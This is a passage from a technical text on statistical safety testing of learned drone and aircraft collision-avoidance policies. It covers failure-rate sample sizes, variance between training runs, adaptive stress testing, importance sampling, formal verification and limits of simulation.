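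n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 episodes per controller, which would produce roughly 24 failures under one and 47 under the other. With only 2,000 episodes each, the test would miss this twofold difference more than half the time. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about 47,000 episodes. Tests of ordinary success rates are much cheaper: *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%.

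Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more episodes. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate, is about 1/√(number of failures). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about ten million episodes at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and more at lower rates. At 20 seconds per episode, 64 processor cores would take 36 days to test one controller under one condition. Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for their fleet of 100 cars.

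Neural networks can be slow to test. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy that ran 41 times slower than the lookup table it was meant to replace. Even after the team sped it up, each encounter took 7.4 seconds. Running their full set of ten million encounters, based on radar recordings, one at a time would have taken more than two years, so they used a subset. Importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often and corrects for it afterwards, can reduce the number of encounters needed.

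If the only question is whether the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, about 300,000 episodes without a failure are enough. A test can also stop early when the answer becomes clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for robot policies that needed up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to scores with more than two outcomes. The stopping rule has to be part of the test's design, because a tester who applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

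### Several failures in one episode

All these formulas assume independent trials. Drones in the same episode affect one another, so 100 episodes with ten drones each give n = 100 for the rule of three, not 1,000.

Clustering also makes an average more uncertain. The filtering study recorded 19 NMACs in 100 episodes. The standard error of that rate is 0.04 per episode if each NMAC occurred in a separate episode, but 0.19, as large as the rate itself, if they all occurred in one. In that case, a tester who treated the NMACs as independent would report an interval more than four times too narrow.

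The simplest remedy is to count the episodes with at least one failure. To keep the total count, the tester can use a bootstrap by drawing 100 whole episodes at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recalculating the average, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If only one or two episodes contain failures, the bootstrap is unreliable and the test needs more episodes.

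### One policy or the training recipe

If the tester trains S policies with one recipe, each from its own seed, and runs each on E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between runs)/S + (variance between episodes)/(S·E)

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. Suppose policies trained with one recipe have an average failure rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between training runs.

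| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error for the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.51 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.24 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.19 points |

Testing one policy in 10,000 episodes estimates its failure rate with a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. The standard error for the training recipe's failure rate is five times larger, and testing the same policy in a million episodes barely reduces it.

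Testing one policy is enough when an operator will deploy that exact network. Variance between training runs doesn't affect the result in that case, so the whole testing budget can go to episodes. If the designers trained ten policies and chose the best, luck probably contributed to its score, so it needs to be tested again on new episodes. Retraining it, even with the same recipe, produces a different policy that needs its own test.

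The rule of three applies to training runs too. If all five policies in the roof sweep pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of future training runs that would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 training runs per method. Its Wilson interval for an outcome seen in none of the 50 runs still extends to 7.1%.

### How much training runs differ

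In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), three training runs of one robot recipe had success rates of 46.8%, 46.4% and 34.8%. The first two runs alone would have made the recipe look very consistent. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same danger with 20 training runs of each method on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

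In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how far such small samples can mislead. They trained five well-known methods 100 times each on 26 video games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how the results changed. Published comparisons on these games had mostly used three or five runs. Estimating a median score precisely took closer to 50 or 100 runs, and the reported scores may have ranked two of the methods in the wrong order.

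Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals but found them too narrow with three runs. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. That makes sense for comparing learning methods on games, but for collision avoidance it could discard the policies that crash, so a safety report should include the worst run.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the variation between training runs from the randomness of the tests. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network 30 times each to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world, then replayed every finished policy three more times. Detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points in success rate between the two kinds would take 3 pairs of training runs, while 10 points would take 11 pairs and 5 points would take 43. Testing each policy three times instead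 of once would reduce the 43 only to 36, because most of the variation was between training runs.

When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks, the pass-or-fail verdict on whether a training run had learned the task changed for 8 of 30 runs. A policy close to the roof's safety limit could likewise pass one test and fail the next, so its measured rate should appear beside the verdict.

The choice of maps added a third source of variation, and the choice of traffic schedules would do the same at the roof. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 pairs of runs when the claim covered only the 64 maps in the test, but 178 when it covered new maps. If a tester runs every policy on the same 20 schedules, the variance of an estimate for other schedules includes an extra term, (variance between schedules)/20, which shrinks only if the tester adds more schedules.

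Results can vary more between starting conditions than between training runs. In *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), a policy learned to bow a simulated string. The averages for ten starting conditions had a spread of 19.4 points, while the averages for five training runs had a spread of 1.3. But averaging over the starting conditions hid some of the difference between runs. The standard deviation across 20 runs in a single test condition was typically about 10 points. A small pilot with several runs and repeated tests can show which kind of variation is larger before the tester commits the full budget.

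### Giving every controller the same scenarios

Running two controllers on the same scenarios removes some of the luck from the comparison. If X and Y are their results, then

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

A hard schedule tends to raise the losses of both controllers, which makes the covariance positive and the difference less noisy. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many episodes. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016) already used this technique, reusing the same random numbers for the intruder's movements with every avoidance method.

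Callari and colleagues ran their two methods on the same 10,000 encounters. Neither method had a collision in 9,910 of them, and both did in 25. The methods differed in the other 65, with 56 collisions under one and 9 under the other. McNemar's test uses only these 65, treating them like the coin tosses. If the methods were equally safe, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × 10⁻⁹. If each method were run on a separate set of encounters, each set would have to be about 1.8 times as large to compare the methods with the same precision.

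The test only rules out chance in those encounters. When Callari and colleagues halved the height of the drone's manoeuvring space, the ranking reversed, with risk ratios of 12.7% for the previously better method and 8.8% for the other.

Using the same random seed is not enough to keep scenarios matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) use disease models to explain why in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most such simulators take all their random numbers from one stream. Once one simulation uses a number that the other does not, every later number may serve a different purpose. At the roof, a drone might land one second earlier under the learned policy than under MVP. The MVP run then draws one more GPS error, the next number in the stream goes to a different drone, and soon the two runs also have different arrivals.

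Klein and colleagues' remedy is to use a separate random-number stream for each kind of event and to tie every draw to a particular individual and time step. A drone simulator can do this by generating the whole arrival schedule in advance and giving each drone its own series of sensor errors, indexed by time. Callari and colleagues checked the matching by comparing the runs without avoidance. Both sets had exactly 980 collisions, as matched runs should.

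Matched random numbers help less as the controllers' effects spread. In a simulated HIV-prevention programme, Klein and colleagues found that matching reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate infections prevented by a factor of 24 after 5 years, but only by a factor of 1.4 after 50, when the programme had affected almost everyone. One early manoeuvre can likewise change the position of every later drone in a queue, so using many short episodes may give better pairing than using a few long ones.

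Matching training seeds may do little to reduce the variance of a comparison. Reveron-Fonseca paired the two kinds of network by training seed, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is about what unrelated runs would have given.

Pairing also exposes a flaw in the roof's pass rule, which requires a policy to have no more losses than MVP. A policy exactly as safe as MVP would fail that comparison almost half the time by chance. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) avoids this by setting a margin: a policy passes if the lower confidence limit on the difference between its success rate and the reference policy's is at least −5 percentage points. Drones would need a far smaller margin, because a 5-point increase could multiply a collision rate many times.

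### Many cells at once

Comparing two equally safe controllers across a sweep of 20 cells gives 20 chances of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm risk, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value below 0.25%. Keeping 80% power in each cell then takes about 1.9 times as many episodes. Callari and colleagues made this correction for three types of intruder, and the result held for each. For exploratory sweeps with many cells, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false.

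The roof's pass rule has the opposite problem. It requires all 30 upper limits, one for each pairing of six combinations and five policies, to be below 10 losses per 100 flight hours. An unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it must pass in the cell where it is unsafe, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. But a safe recipe may fail. With 2,000 flight hours per cell and independent losses, a policy passes a cell with 176 losses or fewer. If the true rate is 8 per 100 hours everywhere, the chance of passing one cell is about 90%, but the chance of passing all 30 is only about 5%. At a true rate of 7, the chance of passing all 30 is about 96%. Designers whose policies are close to the limit therefore need more episodes per cell, and they should calculate how many before the sweep starts.

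### Reading error bars

Murthy and colleagues report 1.146 ± 1.346 losses of separation for their policy trained on ten schedules. The second number is a standard deviation. Reading it as a confidence interval would imply that the number of losses could be negative. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results, so it would be 0.27 for 25 results with this spread.

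*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) computes a 95% interval by multiplying the standard error by 1.96, which works for large samples. A standard deviation estimated from only a few training runs is uncertain, so the correct multiplier is 4.3 for three runs and 2.8 for five.

An operator who is about to train one new policy needs to know how bad an unlucky run can be. The spread across training runs indicates this, but a narrow interval around the recipe's average does not. A graph should therefore be labeled with what its bars represent, how many results they are based on, and whether those results are episodes or training runs.

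## Searching for failures that random runs miss

Random episodes are a slow way to find rare failures because nearly all the episodes are uneventful. Directing the simulator towards failures can save much of the computing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding a disturbance that makes a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two tasks call for a search, but estimating the probability calls for random sampling, because the share of searches that succeed does not measure how often failures would happen in ordinary traffic.

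### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing adds a second learner to the simulator, an adversary that tries to make the policy fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method in detail. At the warehouse roof, it could work like this:

1. The tester fixes the starting positions and supplies a probability model for everything that may vary, such as GPS errors and the manoeuvres of visiting drones.
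2. At each step, the adversary chooses the next GPS errors and the visitors' next manoeuvres.
3. The policy receives the corrupted reports and responds, and the simulator moves the drones.
4. The adversary loses points for improbable choices. At the end, it earns a bonus if there was an NMAC and otherwise loses points in proportion to the miss distance.
5. After many episodes, the search returns the path with the highest score, which the tester can replay.

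The score for an episode is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R, if the episode ends in an NMAC

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not

where xₜ is the adversary's choice in state sₜ, p is its probability under the model, R is the bonus and d is the miss distance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best-scoring path to an NMAC is also the most probable one. The miss distance guides the adversary before it has found any failures, since a pass at 60 m scores better than an equally probable one at 200 m.

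Suppose GPS errors have a standard deviation of 12 m on one axis. Compared with no error, an error of x metres lowers the score by x²/(2 × 12²) points. One error of 36 m lowers it by 4.5 points, while three errors of 12 m lower it by 1.5 points in total. If the single error and the three smaller errors would each cause an NMAC, the search will return the three smaller ones.

The result depends heavily on the noise model. With independent errors, keeping a drone's reported position 30 m off for 30 seconds lowers the adversary's score by about 94 points. The penalty is only about 5.5 points when errors drift with a correlation of 0.95 from one second to the next, because an existing error tends to persist. A search that assumes independent noise would therefore treat a lasting GPS fault as practically impossible. The bonus R also has to be large enough, because if it were zero, the adversary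 would score higher with a harmless, error-free pass at 60 m, which scores −60, than with an NMAC that carries the 94-point penalty.

Some simulators contain software whose internal state the tester cannot read or reset. Lee and colleagues get around this by having the adversary choose seeds for the random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same situation, so the search can return to a promising moment and try another continuation. Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, follows branches that have scored well, with some preference for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new branch, finishes the episode at random and updates the scores of the branches it followed.

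### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. They found NMACs in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three were then told to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any hint of where to look.

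Many of the other NMACs needed an unlikely combination of events, such as two aircraft turning towards each other and crossing in altitude during a pilot's five-second response delay. Lee and colleagues give one such path a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure can help rank similar paths under the same model, but it is not the chance of the event per flight, because a density depends on the units of the variables.

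The sensors in these simulations had no noise, and pilots always obeyed an advisory after a fixed delay. The adversary controlled only the pilots' other actions. The results are therefore evidence about difficult manoeuvres, not bad position data. The method can also search over sensor errors. A tutorial at JuliaCon (2025) used a similar case, in which a series of observation errors leads an avoidance controller into a collision.

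Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and another succeeds. Two simulators run from the same seeds, and the adversary gains points for an NMAC in one and loses points for an NMAC in the other. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 in which ACAS X could have an NMAC while its predecessor, TCAS, avoided one. The reverse search, also from 2,700 situations, found 22. This agrees with random simulations, in which ACAS X is safer, but the counts also depend on how well the search worked in each direction. At the roof, the same method could look for cases where the learned policy has an NMAC and MVP does not, which would be more useful to the designers than cases where both fail.

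### Several learned policies and several causes

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended the method to traffic in which many aircraft run the policy under test. In each episode, 30 simulated airliners flew along two crossing routes. Most used the learned policy, which controls speed. An adversary controlled one, two or five aircraft and could also slow them down, hold their speed or speed them up. An aircraft failed if it came within 3 nautical miles of another.

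| Adversaries | Failed aircraft per episode, trained adversary | Failed aircraft per episode, random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the trained adversary consistently finds more failures than random speed changes do. But with five adversaries, its advantage almost disappears. When some aircraft also lost communication and held their speed, the trained adversary did better in 11 of 12 combinations.

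A separate search used Bayesian optimisation to find dangerous settings instead of dangerous manoeuvres. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries a setting that looks dangerous or has been poorly explored. With every aircraft running the learned policy, the worst minimum airspeed it found gave 1.60 failed aircraft per episode, compared with 1.00 for random settings. When the search could also vary the maximum airspeed, the worst settings it found gave 5.40, compared with 2.60 at random.

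The third search combined these two causes. It chose the minimum airspeed and the number of adversaries before each test, then controlled the adversaries in flight. Its worst result was 7.00 failed aircraft per episode, compared with 4.80 for random choices. A combined search can therefore find worse conditions than random sampling, but this is weak evidence that the two causes make each other worse. The worst airspeed alone gave 1.60 and five adversaries alone gave 5.30, so adding the effects could give up to 6.9. The 7.00 is also the highest of many noisy results, which tends to make it too high, and the search got stuck several times before reaching it.

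All of these scores reward the adversary only for closeness, with no penalty for improbable choices, so the study shows which failures are possible but not how likely they are. Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable, because a policy that controls only speed has few ways to escape an aircraft directed to collide with it.

### Newer searches

Later work has applied the method to other vehicles and focused more on the variety of failures. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes a progression from finding any failure to finding diverse and meaningful ones.

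*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for variety. The team trained an adversary to steer two ships towards a third that had a collision-avoidance system. The adversary could add up to five waypoints to each ship's route and lost points for abrupt changes of direction. The team compared three learning algorithms on 100 traffic cases, with five training runs of each.

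| Learning algorithm | Average share of cases with a collision | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% |

Sitorus and colleagues attribute the best average to memory, but the gap of 1.6 points is well within the variation between training runs. The individual cases are more informative. In one, only soft actor-critic found a collision, because the target ship was fast and intercepting it required a sharp turn that the other two algorithms did not try. In another, soft actor-critic was the only algorithm that did not find a collision. The algorithm with the lowest average can therefore find failures that the others miss, which is a good reason to use more than one.

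They also changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard. The share of cases in which the existing adversary caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%, but after more training against both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55% of cases with either one. Most of the apparent safety improvement came from the adversary having learned to beat the old system. Each new version of a policy therefore needs a new search, and an adversary trained against a learned policy cannot give a fair comparison with MVP.

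Some failures a search finds may be of little use because no policy could have prevented them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a study of simulated driving, counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. With a learned driving controller, about 84% of the collisions were avoidable by this measure. The measure is rough, since 5 m of free space at one moment does not guarantee a safe way out.

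In a drone simulator, the tester can run a stricter check by trying every possible command sequence for the last ten seconds before an NMAC, each from the same starting point. If the policy chooses from three commands each second, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. If none of them avoids the NMAC, either the mistake happened earlier or the NMAC was unavoidable.

### Estimating how often failures happen

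Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from deliberately dangerous simulations. Let p be the probability distribution of disturbances in normal operation. The tester draws N disturbances from another distribution, q, which causes failures more often, and calculates

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if disturbance xᵢ causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight. If a disturbance is 1,000 times more common under q than in normal operation, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The formula divides by N, not by the total weight as in the earlier calculation for a changed traffic mix, because draws concentrated on failures represent ordinary operation badly.

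For example, suppose that a drone has an NMAC whenever a certain sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations. If the error is Gaussian, the probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 32,000. A thousand ordinary draws would probably contain no failures. If the tester instead draws from a Gaussian centred on 4, about half the draws fail. The weight of a draw x is

p(x)/q(x) = exp(8 − 4x)

which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000045 at x = 4.5. Adding the weights of the 500 or so failures and dividing by 1,000 gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

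*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) gives formulas for the relative standard error of plain sampling and importance sampling. With 1,000 importance-sampling draws centred on 4, the error is about 6.7%. Plain sampling would need about seven million draws to be as precise.

The tester in this example knows where the failures are, but in a real simulator, finding a good sampling distribution q is the hard part. The cross-entropy method searches for q in rounds. Each round simulates a batch of disturbances, fits a new distribution that favours those closest to failure, and draws the next batch from it.

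### A narrow error bar around the wrong number

Suppose errors below −4 also cause an NMAC. A large error in one direction might hide an approaching drone, and one in the other direction might make the ownship swerve into a third aircraft. The true failure probability then doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

| 1,000 draws from | Typical estimate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian centred on 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7%, as it appears from the draws |
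| Half centred on 4, half on −4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7% |
| Gaussian centred on 0, standard deviation 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |

The draws centred on 4 give half the true probability, and the results show no sign of the error. Only about one draw in 1.6 quadrillion would fall below −4, but it would have a weight of at least 26 billion, so in theory the method is still correct on average.

The same thing can happen when an algorithm chooses the distribution. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) tests a standard cross-entropy method on a mathematical problem with three separate failure regions. In the hardest version, the average estimate was off by 24%, although the estimates from 50 repeats had a spread of only 7%. Repeating the calculation did not correct the error because the repeats tended to miss the same third region.

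Their own method starts from a distribution that produces extreme values more often, and narrows it gradually. It was more accurate but looked less precise, with an average error of 8% and a spread of 15%. Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead keep separate groups of samples around different failure regions. A tester can do something similar by starting several searches from different conditions, then building q from all the kinds of failure they find. This still misses any kind of failure that none of the searches found. A moderately sized plain random test can reveal a missing region if the missed failures are common enough, because the estimate would then be far below the test's result.

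### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a stated range rather than only a sample. It became practical for collision avoidance partly because researchers had trained small neural networks to compress the large lookup table in ACAS X. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes these networks as among the first applications of neural network verification. A tool can check, for example, that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

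A verification tool can check a whole range of inputs at once by calculating the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between 1 and 4. The tool carries these bounds through the network to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "slow down" is above the highest possible score for every other command, the network chooses "slow down" for every input in the range.

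The ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units both output x, and x is between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but treating their ranges separately allows anything from −1 to 1. The tool can narrow the ranges by splitting the inputs into smaller regions, but the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of intruders.

For the roof, a tool might check that no position error of up to 30 m changes the command in a particular situation. This would cover every error in that range, whereas training only approximates the worst-case errors. But a proof about one command does not show that the drones stay apart. Proving separation also requires a mathematical model of how the drones move, how often reports arrive and what the neighbours do, and the proof holds only if real conditions fit the model's assumptions. Lee and colleagues note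 that users of formal methods often simplify the system or check only part of it to keep the calculation manageable.

### When a search finds nothing

| Method | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random sweep | The policy can fail, and the count gives an estimated rate | The failure rate in the tested conditions is below a calculable limit |
| Worst-case search | The policy can fail, but the rate is unknown | Very little, unless the search can find planted failures |
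| Formal verification | The stated property is false for a particular input | If the proof is complete, the property holds throughout the stated range; if the tool gives up, the question remains open |

A single failure disproves a universal claim, such as "no GPS error of up to 30 m can cause an NMAC", if it occurs within the claim's limits. The claim for the roof, at most 0.1 losses of separation per flight hour, allows some failures, so a single one does not disprove it.

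A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that does. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Sitorus and colleagues could sometimes rule out a collision from the geometry, for instance when a ship was too slow to reach its target. This kind of reasoning will rarely be possible with dense traffic and a learned policy.

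The tester can measure how well a search finds failures by planting flaws in copies of the policy. For example, one copy might ignore any intruder from the west when two others are closer, and another might speed up after three missed messages in a row. The same search then runs on each copy with the same computing budget and no information about the flaw. If 20 independent searches all find a particular flaw, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 86%. If the search then finds no failures in the real policy, that is fairly good evidence that the policy has no flaw that is equally easy to find.

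Planted flaws should range from common to very rare, so that the tester learns how rare a flaw can be before the search misses it. Some copies of the policy should contain two flaws, because a search may keep finding the easier one. A real flaw may still be harder to find than any of the planted ones. If a search finds no failures, repeating it with a different algorithm gives better evidence of their absence than repeating it with the same one.

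### Returning failures to the test set

Designers will want to retrain the policy on the failures and check that it no longer makes the same mistakes. Those cases belong in a separate regression set, which every later version must pass. Each case should include variations, such as slightly different speeds and arrival times, because a policy can learn to handle one exact scenario and still have the underlying problem. The tester could also withhold some failures of each type from the designers to check whether the correction works on cases that weren't used in retraining.

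Failures found by a search must stay out of the random test that estimates the failure rate. If 10,000 random episodes contain 5 failures, the estimated rate is 0.05%. Adding 50 failures from a search raises it to 0.55%, although the policy and the traffic are the same. If the designers then retrain the policy until it passes all 50, the estimate falls elevenfold, back to about 0.05%, even though the policy may be no safer in ordinary traffic.

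The discovered failures can still help the tester choose a distribution q for importance sampling that makes the final estimate more efficient. The tester then fixes q, draws a new set of disturbances from it and calculates the estimate from those draws alone. If a search has found a realistic event that the traffic model leaves out, the tester should correct the model before this final test, because weighting cannot account for an event with zero probability under p.

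## Judging what simulation says about real safety margins

A policy that passes every simulator test has kept simulated drones apart. Concluding that it will also keep real drones apart at the warehouse roof requires further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Supporting evidence | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator and scoring code are correct | Cases calculated by hand; a second simulator written separately | The two simulators disagree on identical inputs, or a known violation goes uncounted |
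| Simulated drones move like real ones | Test flights that repeat the simulated commands | Real drones brake or turn later than predicted |
| Sensor errors are realistic | Position logs compared with an independent reference | Errors are larger, last longer or affect more drones at once than in the model |
| Traffic is realistic | Recorded arrivals at the site or a similar one | Arrival gaps, directions or speeds that the simulator rarely produces |
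| Other vehicles respond realistically | Recorded close encounters; tests with several behaviour models | Visitors give way later than predicted, or not at all |
| Operations stay inside the tested range | Operating limits and live monitoring | Combinations of noise and traffic that the sweep never included |

Strong evidence for one assumption can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. A very accurate flight model, for example, doesn't help if the simulated GPS never has a fault that lasts half a minute.

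### Why more episodes do not correct a wrong model

Suppose that the policy completes a million independent simulated flights without a near mid-air collision (NMAC). By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the NMAC rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. But suppose a sensor fault missing from the simulator affects one real flight in 100,000 and always leads to an NMAC. The fault alone causes 10⁻⁵ NMACs per flight, more than three times the limit calculated from the simulations.

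| Simulated flights without an NMAC | Upper limit from simulation | Real rate from the fault alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |

Extra flights reduce the sampling error and leave the modelling error where it was. By the last row, the real rate is more than 300 times the limit. In general,

real rate = (1 − g) × a + g × b

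where g is the share of real flights with conditions that the simulator leaves out, a is the failure rate in the modelled conditions and b is the failure rate in the others. The simulated flights limit only a. If nobody knows anything about b, it could be as high as 1, so the limit on the real rate can't be lower than g.

Field data can put an upper bound on g, but only slowly. Showing with 95% confidence that a fault affects fewer than one flight in a million takes about three million flights without the fault, or 25 years at 10,000 flights a month. Adding the fault to the simulator is much quicker because it measures b directly, but it works only for faults that somebody has seen or thought of. If the policy avoided an NMAC in 99% of the affected flights in simulation, the fault would add only 10⁻⁷ to the rate.

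### Errors in the code and in the vehicle model

A simulator that checks distances only at each time step can miss NMACs. If two drones approach head-on at a combined 40 m/s and an NMAC means coming within 15 m, they are that close for only 0.75 seconds, even on a direct collision course. Checking once a second will miss a quarter of these NMACs. The tester can avoid this by applying the CPA formula within each step, and can check the scoring code on pairs whose closest approach is easy to calculate by hand.

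Errors in the vehicle model can also use up a safety margin. If a simulated drone slows from 20 to 5 m/s instantly but the real one takes 6 seconds at a steady deceleration, the real drone travels 45 m further in that time, which is nearly all of a protected zone's 50 m radius. Testers can check for this error by having one drone fly the commands from a simulated encounter alone, which is inexpensive and puts no other aircraft at risk.

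Training partly in a simpler flight model can save time because a detailed one takes longer to run. *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution* (Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek, 2025) tested this with five learning algorithms, each trained for 3 million steps divided between a simple simulator and a detailed one. With 60% of its training in the simple simulator, soft actor-critic earned 24% more reward in the detailed simulator than when it had trained only there, and training took 20% less time. Another algorithm, DDPG, earned 37% more reward and trained in 16% less time with 40% of its training in the simple simulator.

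The benefit appeared only in off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current version's experience, and mixed training made little difference to them or made them worse. Moec and colleagues suggest that stored experience may make the switch between simulators less abrupt. The results are encouraging for training efficiency, but they compare scores inside a simulator, and a 24% gain in reward does not mean that losses of separation fell by 24%. Running one finished policy on the same schedules in both simulators would be a more useful safety test. A large difference in losses of separation would show that the policy depends on something the simple simulator leaves out. Close agreement would be weaker evidence, since both simulators may use the same unrealistic GPS model.

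Learned policies are especially sensitive to simulator errors because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including exploiting its flaws. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car that could swing its steering from one extreme to the other in a single time step, which no real car can do. Policies that exploit this flaw weave from side to side on real hardware, so the team added a penalty of 2 points for every full reversal. MVP is not trained, so it cannot learn to exploit such flaws, and a comparison in simulation can therefore favour the learned policy.

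### What ten trials on a real vehicle allow

The team trained two policies to pass 15 other cars on a simulated racetrack, one driving with the traffic and the other against it, then ran them on a one-tenth-scale car without further training. At a model intersection, a second car approached from the right, head-on or from the left. The team compared the policies with a conventional controller that repeatedly calculates the best path over a short horizon. Each method had ten trials per approach direction at 1 m/s.

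| Collisions avoided in ten trials | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Policy trained with the traffic | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy trained against the traffic | 8 | 6 | 7 |

These trials show that a policy trained on racing can work on a real vehicle with real sensor data, which simulation alone could not establish. They are much weaker evidence about which method is safest. In the side-on tests, each learned policy beat the conventional controller by one trial. The largest difference was 6 against 1, in the head-on test. If two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For 6 against 3, the figure is about 37%. The Wilson interval for 6 successes in 10 trials is 31% to 83%.

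Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the conventional controller's head-on collisions to slow computation. The controller took 13.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.2 for the learned policy. But if both cars were moving at 1 m/s, they would get only 26 mm closer in 13.2 milliseconds, so the delay seems unlikely to explain much. The controller's simplified vehicle model or short horizon may matter more.

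The low speed also limits what the trials can establish about emergency manoeuvres. A full-size car taking a turn ten times as wide with the same sideways acceleration would travel at about 3.2 m/s, or 11 km/h. The policies were trained to drive at the limits of tyre grip, and a test at that speed may not come near those limits.

### When recorded traffic starts to react

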